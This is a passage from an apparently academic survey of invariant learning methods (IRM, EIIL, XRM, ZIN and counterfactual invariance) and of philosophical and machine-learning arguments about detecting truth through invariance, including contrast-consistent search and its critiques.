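IRM and IB-IRM require a record of which environment each example came from, and many datasets do not include one. Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data cannot replace this record, using two hypothetical worlds in which different features are stable. The table gives every probability in these worlds, with a picture's shape and colour as the features. Each world has two equally large environments, and each pair of figures gives their values in order.

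| What matches the label | Pooled data | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% | 60%, 67.5% | 68%, 59.5% |
| Shape only | 11.25% | 15%, 7.5% | 12%, 10.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 20%, 22.5% | 17%, 25.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 5%, 2.5% | 3%, 4.5% |

The two environments average to the pooled column in both worlds, so an algorithm given only that column must return the same answer for both worlds, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

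### Environments inferred from a model's mistakes

Methods that infer environments from pooled data break this tie by assuming that the feature a network learns most readily is the spurious one.

EIIL, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), first trains an ordinary model, then looks for the split of the data into two groups on which that model most violates the invariance condition. A method such as IRM then trains on those groups. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) explains that the split is a list of probabilities, one per training example, and that it could also help with fairness when nobody has recorded people's demographic group.

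Colored MNIST shows why this can work. If the first model relies only on colour, the pictures are split by whether their colour matches the label. Colour is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while shape matches the label 75% of the time in both. This split shows that colour is unstable more clearly than the original environments, where colour was right 80% and 90% of the time. But if the first model relies on shape, the same procedure makes shape look unstable and colour invariant. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports that the method finds useful environments only when the first model has the wrong bias, so a better first model gives a worse result.

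The first model must therefore rely on the spurious feature and on little else, which usually means stopping its training at the right moment. Choosing that moment has required validation data with environments marked by people, the very information that was missing. Without such data, EIIL classified only 64.5% of the worst-served group correctly on Waterbirds, against 78.7% with it. (Waterbirds contains waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Landbirds on water make up 1% of the pictures and are the hardest group.)

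Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, remove this requirement by using two networks instead of one:

1. Split the training data at random into halves and train one network on each.
2. At each training step, let each network predict the examples it does not train on. If it confidently disagrees with a label, change that label to its prediction, with a probability that grows with its confidence. For two classes, a confidence of 90% gives an 80% chance of a change.
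3. Continue until the networks have reinforced each other's shortcuts. Among the settings tried, keep those that led to the most changed labels.
4. Put each example that either network gets wrong into one environment and the rest into the other.

On Waterbirds and three other standard datasets, a method that minimizes the error of the worst group reached an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4% with XRM's environments, about 80.5% with human-defined ones, and 67% with none. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was 69.7% with XRM's environments and 10.1% with the original ones, because XRM's separate the pictures by whether colour matches the label. On five DomainBed datasets, XRM's environments helped less, improving on ERM by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 3.1 for human-defined environments.

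The paper also tests XRM in both of Lin and colleagues' worlds, and in two more where shape is the better predictor in the pooled data. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that uses only the stable feature.

| Stable feature | Shape and colour match the label, pooled | ERM | XRM | Stable feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75%, 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75%, 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
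| Shape | 85%, 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85%, 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM outperforms ERM when the stable feature is harder to learn than the spurious one, and does worse when it is easier. The first two rows have identical pooled data, as do the last two, so a user cannot tell from the data which method to apply. Pezeshki and colleagues recommend XRM when the user wants the network to ignore what it learns fastest. That is often sensible for photographs, but the choice depends on a judgement about the task.

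### Environments from side information

Lin and colleagues replace this judgement with extra data. Their method, ZIN, uses a variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, and learns to sort examples into environments by $Z$ alone. Training searches for the sorting that makes the current features appear least stable, and for features that stay stable under that sorting. The penalty in each inferred environment is how much better a classifier fitted to that environment would perform than the shared one.

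This works under two conditions on $Z$. First, $Z$ must give no information about the label beyond what the invariant features give, or the method discards invariant features. Second, for every spurious feature, some way of sorting the data by $Z$ must make the feature's relation to the label vary, or the method keeps that feature. Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient under further assumptions about the features. They first prove this for the case where the method keeps or drops whole variables, then extend it to linear mixtures.

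Under the first condition, the sorting must not depend on the label. If all the cows went into one environment and all the camels into another, even the outline would fail the test, because every picture in an environment would have the same label whatever its outline. EIIL gives each example its own weight, so it can produce splits like this. In a simulation where the spurious relation changed over time, EIIL's worst test accuracy was 16.8%, compared with 85.4% for ZIN with the time as $Z$ and 85.5% for IRM with the true environments.

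On real data, ZIN's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of $Z$. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognize smiles in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature, and did not give ZIN the gender labels. With one other attribute as $Z$, such as whether the person looks young, the worst accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which was given gender, reached 75.0%. In a second task, models trained to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa were tested in Africa. Their accuracy was 66.1% with location as $Z$ but 62.5% with climate, which breaks the first condition because it helps to predict land cover.

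Neither condition can be checked without knowing the invariant features. Lin and colleagues suggest reasoning about causes instead, and requiring that $Z$ be neither a cause nor an effect of the label, except through the invariant features.

### Pairs that differ only in the nuisance

A more direct way to supply the missing knowledge is to give a model pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance and require the same answer for both. For example, two pictures of the same cow, one on grass and one on sand, isolate the background better than pictures of cows from two countries, because the paired pictures differ in nothing else.

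For a linear predictor with weights $v$, equal answers on a pair $x$ and $x'$ require $v \cdot (x - x') = 0$, so each pair removes one direction that the predictor can use. If each picture from the earlier example is written as (outline, grass, fences), a pair that differs only in grass forces the weight on grass to zero, and a pair that differs only in fences does the same for fences. A pair that replaces some grass with an equal amount of fence differs by $(0, 1, -1)$, so the predictor can still use the sum of the two. With $d_e$ spurious features, $d_e$ pairs are enough if their differences are linearly independent, whereas IRM needs more than $d_e$ environments. A neural network needs many more pairs, since it can give equal answers on the pairs it has seen and different ones elsewhere.

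The assumption is that the pairs are true counterfactuals. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the term exactly. Let $Z$ now be the nuisance itself, and let $X(z)$ be the input that would have occurred if $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'.$$

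Replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review is easy, but changing the sentiment of the whole review is much harder, because a more enthusiastic customer might also have written more, and in more detail. Swapping "great" for "bad" without changing the length may therefore not produce the review an unhappy customer would have written.

Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of counterfactual invariance that ordinary data can reveal, provided the data record $Z$ or a stand-in for it. As with Wang and Veitch's conditions, these depend on what causes what:

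- **The label produces the text.** A film's star rating shapes the review, and the film's genre is the nuisance. Predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.
- **The text produces the label, and a hidden factor links the label to the nuisance.** In the earlier example of helpful reviews, predictions must be independent of the review's sentiment overall.
- **The text produces the label, and the link comes from how the data were selected.** Predictions must be independent of the nuisance among examples with the same label, provided that the nuisance has no real bearing on the label.

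Training then adds a penalty for violating the relevant condition. If $Z$ is sex or race, the two conditions are demographic parity and equalized odds, which are standard but competing definitions of fairness.

Meeting the right condition is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because the condition constrains the distribution of predictions and not each prediction. Suppose changing the genre raised the predicted rating of half the reviews and lowered that of the other half, without changing the overall distribution. The penalty would be zero even though genre affected every prediction, and detecting the effect would require actual pairs of reviews that differ only in genre.

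Veitch and colleagues also prove that the counterfactually invariant predictor that is most accurate in training is the most accurate such predictor in a new environment, provided that the causal relations and label frequencies stay the same and only the hidden factor or the selection changes. When the label produces the text, this needs no further assumption. When the text produces the label, the nuisance must have no real bearing on the label, and a hidden factor may only add to the label's value. If the hidden factor also changed how the text affects the label, no predictor learned in one environment could be relied on in another.

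The table lists the assumptions behind each repair. The guarantees for IRM, the bottleneck and ZIN apply to exact solutions of their objectives with unlimited data, not to the penalties used to train networks.

| Repair | Assumption | Guarantee | Who must supply the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM with optimality conditions | Whatever is invariant in training is invariant everywhere, and training covers every value of the stable input | Lowest worst-case error | Whoever collects the environments |
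| Extrapolated penalty | New environments continue the differences between training ones | None for new environments | Whoever decides how far to extrapolate |
| Information bottleneck with IRM | Spurious features are noisy copies of invariant ones, which stay within their training range | Lowest worst-case error in linear classification | Whoever knows the rate of wrong labels and which feature is simpler |
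| EIIL and XRM | Networks learn the spurious feature first | None | Whoever judges that the easy feature is the spurious one |
| ZIN | Side information adds nothing about the label beyond the invariant features, and exposes every spurious one | Recovers the invariant features | Whoever knows how the side information relates to the label |
| Pairs | The two examples differ only in the nuisance | Removes every direction in which the pairs differ, for linear predictors | Whoever makes the pairs |
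| Counterfactual invariance without pairs | The data record the nuisance, and the causal direction is known | The best invariant predictor stays the best invariant one when only the spurious link changes | Whoever knows the nuisance and what causes what |

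## The claim that truth is what stays invariant across contexts

The repairs described so far look for features that keep the same relation to a label. A more ambitious claim is that true statements hold in every context, while false ones hold only in some. If that is right, comparing contexts could separate true statements from false ones without labels. The claim grew out of the philosophy of physics, and Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, applies it to language models in *Against All Likelihood*.

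### Nozick's account of objective facts

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed the subject in the article *Invariance and objectivity* (1998) and gave his full account in the book *Invariances* (2001). For Nozick, an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. A transformation is a change of context, such as a different observer or way of measuring, and the admissible ones are those under which an objective fact must stay the same.

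Temperature scales are a simple case. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The numbers change with the scale, so they are not objective facts about temperature, but it is an objective fact that the gap between the second and third temperatures is twice the gap between the first and second, because this holds on both scales.

Nozick's main example comes from the theory of relativity. Suppose one observer measures 5 seconds between two flashes of light and a distance of 3 light-seconds (a light-second is the distance light travels in a second). An observer who moves from the first flash to the second at 60% of the speed of light measures 4 seconds and no distance. The square of the time minus the square of the distance is 16 for both. Physicists call this combination the space-time interval, and every observer in steady motion gets the same value.

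Nozick lists three marks of an objective fact. People can reach it by different routes, such as sight and touch, or experiments in two laboratories. They can come to agree about it, and it holds whatever anyone believes, wants or measures. He argues that invariance explains all three. His account uses invariance to separate objective facts from subjective ones. Both kinds are already true, so using invariance to separate true statements from false ones is a further step.

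### From objective facts to true statements

Lopez-Paz takes that step by treating "truth" and "objective fact" as synonyms. He criticizes maximum likelihood, the main principle for training language models, which adjusts a model to make its training text as probable as possible. A true statement can be improbable, as when a particular person wins the lottery, and a false one can be probable, as when the training text repeats a lie a million times.

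He adds that the training error measures confidence as well as correctness. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% has an error of 0.67 on the usual logarithmic scale, and one that gives it 49% has an error of 0.71. The errors are almost equal, although only the first model picks the right answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1% makes the same wrong choice as the one at 49%, but its error is 4.6.

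In his main example, the training text endlessly repeats that the capital of France is Berlin. A model trained by maximum likelihood gives Berlin a high probability, as the objective requires. A person would want to hear the claim from the radio, friends, newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers before believing it, and would dismiss it if the biggest source made it but all the others contradicted it.

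If one website contributes 910 sentences that name Berlin, and nine other sources contribute ten sentences each that name Paris, Berlin has 91% of the sentences but only one of the ten sources. Strict invariance would reject both answers because neither holds in all ten sources. Choosing Paris requires either giving each source one vote or having a reason to distrust the website.

The underlying rule, "frame your question so its answer matches across situations", comes from his book *The Invariance Principle* (2026), which presents it as a tool for finding correlations that hold across diverse collections of data. IRM is the mathematical form of this rule, with contexts represented as environments.

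Written out as premises, the argument for judging statements in this way is:

1. A true statement holds in every admissible context.
2. A false statement fails in at least one admissible context.
3. The contexts that someone consults include one in which the false statement fails.

It follows that a statement is true if it holds in every context consulted. "Holds" must mean that the people, documents or measurements in a context support the statement. It cannot mean that the statement's truth value stays the same, because that is also the case for a false statement such as "Berlin is the capital of France".

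Premise 1 is that truth implies invariance, and premise 2 is that invariance implies truth. Accepting a statement because it passes the test requires premises 2 and 3, since premise 1 only ensures that the test does not reject true statements. Invariant causal prediction has the same asymmetry because the direct causes of a target are invariant, but an invariant set of variables may contain effects of the target.

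### Truths that change with the context

Many true statements hold in one context and fail in another. Colin McGinn, who reviewed *Invariances* for The New York Review of Books in 2002, gives the example "I am hot", which can be true when one person says it and false when another does. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, imagines two people facing each other at dinner. "The salt is to the right of the pepper" is true from one seat and false from the other. The truth of statements about the present can likewise change with time. Lopez-Paz himself warns against using periods of time as contexts when a model keeps learning, because the model would discard new facts.

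Adding the missing detail often keeps a statement true across contexts. "The salt is to the right of the pepper, seen from the north side of the table" is true from every seat, and a true statement that includes its date stays true afterwards.

This is harder for matters of taste. A speaker can replace "asparagus is tasty" with "asparagus is tasty to me". But on a view Dasgupta attributes to the philosopher John MacFarlane, the truth of the original judgment depends on the assessor's palate. The same judgment by the same person is then true for one assessor and false for another, and nothing the speaker knows would complete it. Lopez-Paz wants an answer that remains true whoever assesses it, and neither "asparagus is tasty" nor its denial does.

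Nozick accepts that some facts are not objective. He calls the number he is thinking of a subjective fact because other people have no access to it, though McGinn objects that they could ask him. Truth therefore implies invariance only for objective facts, and treating "true" and "invariant" as synonyms hides the exceptions. This does no harm when the question is the capital of France. But whether a dose of medicine is safe depends on the patient, and the only answer that holds for all patients may be that it depends on their weight.

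The test also has difficulty with truths that few sources report. A lottery win may appear in only one local newspaper, yet it is objective in Nozick's sense because anyone could check it. If the test counts other sources' silence against a statement, it discounts improbable truths much as maximum likelihood does. Counting only contradictions would avoid this, but it would admit every claim that nobody has disputed.

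### Falsehoods that pass in every available context

Newton's mechanics is false, according to relativity, but its predictions are almost exactly right at low speeds and in weak gravity. Someone who compared ordinary laboratories in different countries and decades would have found that it worked in all of them. Nozick uses this case to warn that any present theory may succeed only because it matches an undiscovered true theory in the domain tested so far.

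Lopez-Paz quotes the warning and compares it to a neural network that learns to add three-digit binary numbers without error but may then fail on four-digit ones. He uses both cases to argue against relying on low training error, but relying on agreement across contexts has the same problem if all the contexts come from the same domain. For example, testing the network on many different three-digit sums would not reveal a failure on four digits.

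Whether a falsehood fails in some context depends on how varied the admissible contexts are. Changing the font, for example, never exposes the false claim that Berlin is the capital of France. A direct check, such as a visit to the French parliament, would expose it, but that check settles the matter by itself and the other contexts add little. If the admissible contexts are all texts, a falsehood that every text repeats will pass.

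The main objection Lopez-Paz discusses is that a model trained on enough data would see every correlation in every context, so an explicit principle of invariance would be unnecessary. He answers that the world keeps producing new contexts. That is a good reply, but it also means a statement that holds in all of today's contexts may fail in a later one.

Some philosophers defend the step from invariance to objectivity that the argument needs. In *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, a 2007 book about symmetry in physics, Debs and Redhead hold that invariance is sufficient for objectivity but not necessary. They start from the idea that objective facts look the same from any perspective. In *A new perspective on objectivity and conventionalism* (Nounou, Dorato and colleagues, 2010), a symposium on the book, Sebastian Lutz and Stephan Hartmann object that this analysis compares mathematical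 representations with an idealized model but leaves out how that model relates to the world, so at best it describes how different representations relate to one another. Comparing a language model's answers under different prompts has the same limitation, because the comparison does not involve the facts the answers describe.

### Sources that share an error

Lopez-Paz asks for independent sources, whose agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among sources that copy one another. Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and five sources that are each right 90% of the time confirm it. If their errors are independent, the odds that the claim is true are $9^5$, or 59,049, to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds are 9 to 1.

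Even a small chance of a shared mistake removes most of the benefit of agreement among sources. Suppose each source is wrong a tenth of the time, independently of the others, except for a 1% chance that all of them repeat the same wrong answer, perhaps because they rely on one faulty report. Five confirmations then give odds of about 58 to 1. Ten give only about 35 to 1, because ten independent sources would seldom all be right. With enough sources, unanimity is more likely to come from a shared mistake than from every source independently being right.

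The sources in the Berlin example are not independent in real life, because teachers learn from encyclopedias and journalists read other journalists. An error that spreads this way resembles the sum of grass and fences in the earlier example, which was stable in both training countries but not elsewhere.

Counting by source also requires knowing where each sentence came from. Maximum likelihood weights sentences without using a separate record of their sources, which brings back the problem that Lin and colleagues found with pooled data. Text is a more favourable case than theirs because a newspaper article usually reads differently from a forum post, so a language model may have learned a good deal about which kinds of source say what. It is much less likely to have learned which sources copied from each other.

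### Choosing the admissible transformations

All three premises depend on which changes of context count as admissible, and the choice can reverse the result. When someone moves a bottle, its shape and colour stay the same and its position changes. By Nozick's test, the shape is then objective and the position is not. But McGinn points out that someone can also dent or repaint the bottle without moving it, and then its position stays the same while its shape or colour changes. Nobody thinks a bottle's position is less objective than its shape. He makes a similar point about relativity. Observers in relative motion measure different lengths, but those lengths do not depend on anyone's mind, and anyone can measure them.

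Debs and Redhead likewise insist that invariance is always relative to specified transformations. Lutz and Hartmann see the core question as whether the world determines one set of transformations or people choose it by convention. Lopez-Paz agrees that a definition of objectivity is incomplete unless it specifies the transformations. He cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who doubted that there is always a clear answer in nature, and the philosopher Federica Russo, who writes that social scientists have no "golden recipe" for choosing the populations on which to test a causal claim.

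Nozick replies that nobody can know the admissible transformations in advance. Scientists work them out together with the facts, starting from the regularities that evolution has equipped people to notice. They adjust a theory, its mathematical form, a set of transformations and a list of invariant quantities until all of these fit together, and adjust them again when a new fact doesn't fit. For example, classical physics used transformations under which lengths and durations stay the same for all observers. When this conflicted with experiment, physicists adopted the Lorentz transformations, under which the space-time interval is invariant but length and duration are not.

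The reply looks circular, because the objective facts are those that survive the admissible transformations, and scientists judge transformations partly by whether the facts survive them. The Berlin example shows the problem. Someone who believes the capital is Paris can treat the big website as propaganda and find that all the remaining sources agree. Someone who believes it is Berlin can treat the nine other sources as propaganda and also find perfect agreement. Each belief is then stable across the contexts its holder admits. A commentary on Nozick's ethics from the Mises Institute contains a similar objection, that the result of generalizing a moral principle depends on which principle one starts with.

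In physics, experiments can break the circle. The classical transformations imply that moving clocks keep the same time as stationary ones, and measurements can show this is wrong whatever a physicist assumes about admissibility. Nozick relies on this when he says that new facts upset the fit and that new transformations can yield testable predictions. His reply is therefore not viciously circular for a science that keeps receiving new observations, but it is the observations that separate the rival answers. Without them, adjusting facts and contexts to each other can produce either Paris or Berlin as the answer.

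Philosophers of physics have a related dispute over whether symmetry shows what is real. A symmetry of a law is, roughly, a transformation that leaves the law true. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, describes a world of particles that obey Newton's laws. If every particle moved 5 miles per hour faster north, all masses, distances and accelerations would stay the same, so the laws would still hold, but each particle's absolute velocity (its speed and direction through space itself) would be different. Many physicists and philosophers conclude that absolute velocity is not real.

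Dasgupta asks what justifies this conclusion. To avoid circularity, he assumes that we can identify the symmetries without already believing that the quantity is unreal. His answer is that absolute velocity is undetectable, and that a good theory leaves out undetectable structure. He argues that this justification works only if the definition of a symmetry refers to what observers can tell apart, and that the usual mathematical definitions are not enough.

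That answer has also met objections. Read and Møller-Nielsen, in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, worry that such definitions make symmetry redundant as a guide to reality, presumably because anyone who knows what is detectable can discard the rest directly. *On Surplus Structure Arguments* (2018) drops the requirement to identify the relevant symmetries before interpreting the theory. Earman (2023), in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*, argues that some symmetries do not indicate any redundancy in a theory, and Bueno (2006), in *The Methodological Character of Symmetry Principles*, regards symmetries as principles of method that do not reveal what exists. By contrast, *The Epiphenomena Argument for Symmetry-to-Reality Inference* (2022) defends the inference from symmetry to reality, arguing that quantities that vary do not affect how the invariant ones change over time, and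 that a theory is worse for including them.

The defenders infer that a quantity is unreal because it varies, which amounts to saying that only invariant quantities are real. This is the counterpart of "truth implies invariance". It leaves open whether everything invariant is real, so even if the defenders are entirely right, their view does not support the claim that a statement is true because it holds in every context.

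### A procedure for language models

Lopez-Paz sketches how a language model could apply the idea when it answers a question. The contexts are prompts that set a persona, a discipline, a framing or a language. There are five steps:

1. Give the model a question.
2. Ask the model which perspectives or nuisance factors could change the answer, and turn its replies into prompts.
3. Have the model answer the question under each prompt, with its reasoning if available.
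4. Show the model all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
5. If desired, train the model further on the question and the invariant answer.

In his example, the model diagnoses a patient's symptoms in the personas of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the symptoms are painful joints, tiredness and darkened skin, the rheumatologist might suggest joint damage from excess iron, the haematologist an inherited iron disorder, and the endocrinologist diabetes caused by iron in the pancreas. The three diagnoses differ, but all involve excess iron.

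Self-consistency, a form of majority voting, instead has a model answer the same prompt many times and chooses the most frequent answer. If a model prompted to act as a rheumatologist named rheumatoid arthritis in 12 of 20 answers, the vote would choose rheumatoid arthritis, however strongly the persona had influenced the answers. The invariance procedure varies the persona and keeps only what the answers have in common, which may be improbable under every single prompt. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. If there are too many contexts, the common part may be too vague to use.

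Lopez-Paz acknowledges that IRM showed limited advantages over ordinary training, but he gives a reason to expect better results here. A classifier returns only a label, which reveals little about how it was reached, whereas a language model can also return its reasoning. If it reasons that an unfamiliar bird must be a waterbird because there is water in the background, its reliance on a spurious feature is visible. When two answers disagree, the model can look for the point where their reasoning diverges. Lopez-Paz notes that this depends on the written reasoning matching the process that produced the answer.

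He reports no experiments, so the paper doesn't show whether the procedure beats majority voting or how often the common part of the answers is false. The fourth step also depends on the model's judgment. In the iron example, the model has to recognize that three differently worded diagnoses share a cause, and it could miss a shared element or invent one.

According to Lopez-Paz, in the second step the model itself carries out Nozick's joint search for facts and admissible transformations. But this leaves out the part of Nozick's account that breaks the circle, because the same model proposes the contexts, answers in each of them and decides what the answers share, without any new observations.

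Lopez-Paz concedes much of this, writing that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal answers that depend on how a question is framed, but not errors shared by the whole training corpus. Finding those errors, he writes, requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments. Other models help only as far as their training text differs, and retrieved documents may repeat the same error.

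So the procedure could catch the falsehood about Berlin if it came from one kind of source and the model had learned from others that the capital is Paris. If the whole corpus named Berlin, every persona would probably give the same answer, and the optional fifth step would train the model to give that answer more confidently.

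## What invariance without labels leaves undetermined

Lopez-Paz's procedure keeps IRM's environments, in the form of prompts, but drops the labels. Every training picture in Colored MNIST comes with a label, so IRM can check whether a feature has the same relation to the label in each environment. A language model that answers a question under ten prompts produces ten answers and no record of which are right. The only thing left to check is whether the answer itself stays the same:

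$$f(s, c) = f(s, c') \quad \text{for every statement } s \text{ and all prompts } c \text{ and } c',$$

where $f(s, c)$ is the model's verdict on the statement $s$ under the prompt $c$. The counterfactual pairs described earlier impose the same kind of equality, but there the labels still determined what the predictor had to predict. Without labels, a model that says "true" to everything meets the condition perfectly.

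| | IRM | Truth from prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | Training environments | Wordings, personas, languages |
| Target | A label for every example | None |
| What has to stay the same | The average label given the features | The verdict on each statement |
| What excludes a constant answer | The training error | Nothing, unless someone adds a further requirement |

### What survives rewording

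"Paris is the capital of France", "France's capital city is Paris" and a French translation of either have the same content, so any property that depends only on content is the same for all three. Truth is such a property, but so are the topic and whether most people believe the claim. Rewording or translating a sentence can reveal that a classifier depends on length or language, but it cannot show which property of the content the classifier depends on.

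There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways to answer "true" or "false" to twenty statements with different contents, and each way can stay the same however the statements are reworded. Adding a thousand paraphrases of each statement would not change this number, because paraphrases add no new contents.

### Negation and logic

A natural further requirement is that a statement and its negation receive opposite labels. This excludes topic, since "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" are both about geography. For 20 such pairs, it reduces the number of possible labelings from about 1.1 trillion to 1,048,576. In general, $n$ pairs leave $2^n$ labelings, because the two labels can be assigned in either order within each pair.

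Full logical consistency is a stricter requirement, but it excludes labelings only when the truth of some statements limits the truth of others. For example, the statements that Rome is south of Milan, that Milan is south of Zurich and that Rome is south of Zurich have eight possible labelings. Two are inconsistent, one that accepts the first two statements and rejects the third, and one that rejects the first two and accepts the third. If 20 statements are independent, so that no combination of them settles another, all 1,048,576 labelings are consistent but only one is correct. Adding compound statements such as "the first and the second are both true" does not reduce the number of consistent labelings, since the labels of the original 20 already determine the labels of the compounds.

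The table applies these requirements to four properties of a statement, assuming that everyone has an opinion and that there are no ties.

| Property | Same after rewording | Opposite for the negation | Logically consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is about geography | Yes | No | No |
| Most people believe it | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| One consistent but mistaken person believes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
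| It is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Majority opinion can fail the last test. If one person believes both A and B, another only A and a third only B, then most of them believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B". A single person with consistent but false beliefs passes every test. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, summarize a related objection by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that coherence alone cannot isolate truth and that a method relying on it may pick out commonly held beliefs instead.

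### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, applies the negation requirement inside a language model. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022, on the idea that a model's knowledge should obey the laws of probability and that few other features would. The method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. It has five steps:

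1. Turn each yes-or-no question $q_i$, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, $x_i^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x_i^-$ ending in "No".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record the activations in one layer.
3. Subtract from each activation the average over all texts with the same ending, and divide by the standard deviation. This stops the probe from simply reading the last word.
4. Train a linear probe $p$, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimize the loss below.
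5. Average $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

The first term of the loss is zero if the probe's two outputs add up to 1. The second pushes one output towards zero, because otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, and outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Even with a loss of zero, we can't tell which of the two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the interpretation with an accuracy above 50%, which requires some labels.

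Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that truth does not achieve a lower loss than other binary features. Their first theorem covers any function $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as one that indicates whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe outputs $h(q_i)$ for the text ending in "Yes" and $1 - h(q_i)$ for the one ending in "No". The outputs add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. The probe then answers each question with $h(q_i)$.

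Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem starts from any probe $p$ and any set of answers $g$. Replacing both outputs with 1 minus their value wherever the answer of $p$ differs from $g$ produces a new probe that gives the answers $g$. In the example above, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the first term stays at 0.01. The second term would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because in the original loss it depends only on how close the outputs are to 0. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a flaw and use a symmetric version, which squares the smallest of the two outputs and their distances from 1. This version is 0.01 in both cases, so the total loss is the same for both probes.

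All $2^n$ labelings of $n$ questions can therefore reach the same loss. The theorems show that a probe exists for each labeling, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training would find it. That depends on the method's inductive biases, which lead training to one solution among several that fit equally well.

### Planted features

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice, using three language models. Their main results come from the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. They trained probes with CCS and two standard methods that ignore consistency, using 50 random starting points per method. The standard methods were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

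One experiment tested PCA, k-means and CCS on whether film reviews were positive. All three did well on the original prompts. The researchers then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy. The added word is the same in both texts of a pair, so a probe that read only this word could not give them opposite outputs. The CCS probes that sorted by the word must have read a combination, such as "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative", which is evidently available to a linear probe in the model's activations.

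In a more realistic version, each prompt contained a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model was more resistant, and it showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt ("positive" or "negative") match, rather than track Alice's beliefs.

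In a third experiment, the prompt included no opinion about the question. The model had to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics, and the rest mostly gave the right answers. The probes were trained on the same data with the same loss and differed only in their random starting points. PCA and k-means were mostly accurate, as was the instruction-tuned model.

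Invariance across prompts could exclude all three planted features. If the same review appeared once with "Banana" and once with "Shed", or once with each of Alice's possible opinions, a verdict that followed the planted feature would change. This works because the researchers knew what they had planted and could vary it. A consistent but mistaken person's belief about a statement's content stays the same across prompts, so varying the prompt would not expose it.

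### Whether linear probes or salience narrow the choice

With few questions, the theorems still largely apply to CCS, even though its linear probe cannot express every labeling. A probe that reads 4,096 activations can fit almost any labeling of 2,000 questions with a loss close to zero, provided that the activations are linearly independent apart from the dependencies that step 3 creates. The only exceptions are answering "yes" to everything and "no" to everything, which step 3 rules out by making the average activation of each group zero.

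With many more questions, a linear probe can fit only a small share of the labelings, mainly those that match features the language model represents linearly, but truth is not the only such feature. The probes that found "Banana" or Alice's opinion were all linear. Similar probes trained with labels did well in all the experiments, so the right answers were also linearly readable from the same activations, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored those answers.

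Burns has also argued that few features satisfy the consistency requirements, so someone could list them and identify the model's knowledge among them. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. A model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent.

Another reply is that truth is usually the most salient feature, the one that stands out most in the activations, and that nobody adds "Banana" to real data. The evidence does suggest that salience decides the outcome. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, CCS and PCA made similar predictions, although PCA ignores consistency. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether truth is reliably salient, using more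 methods and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

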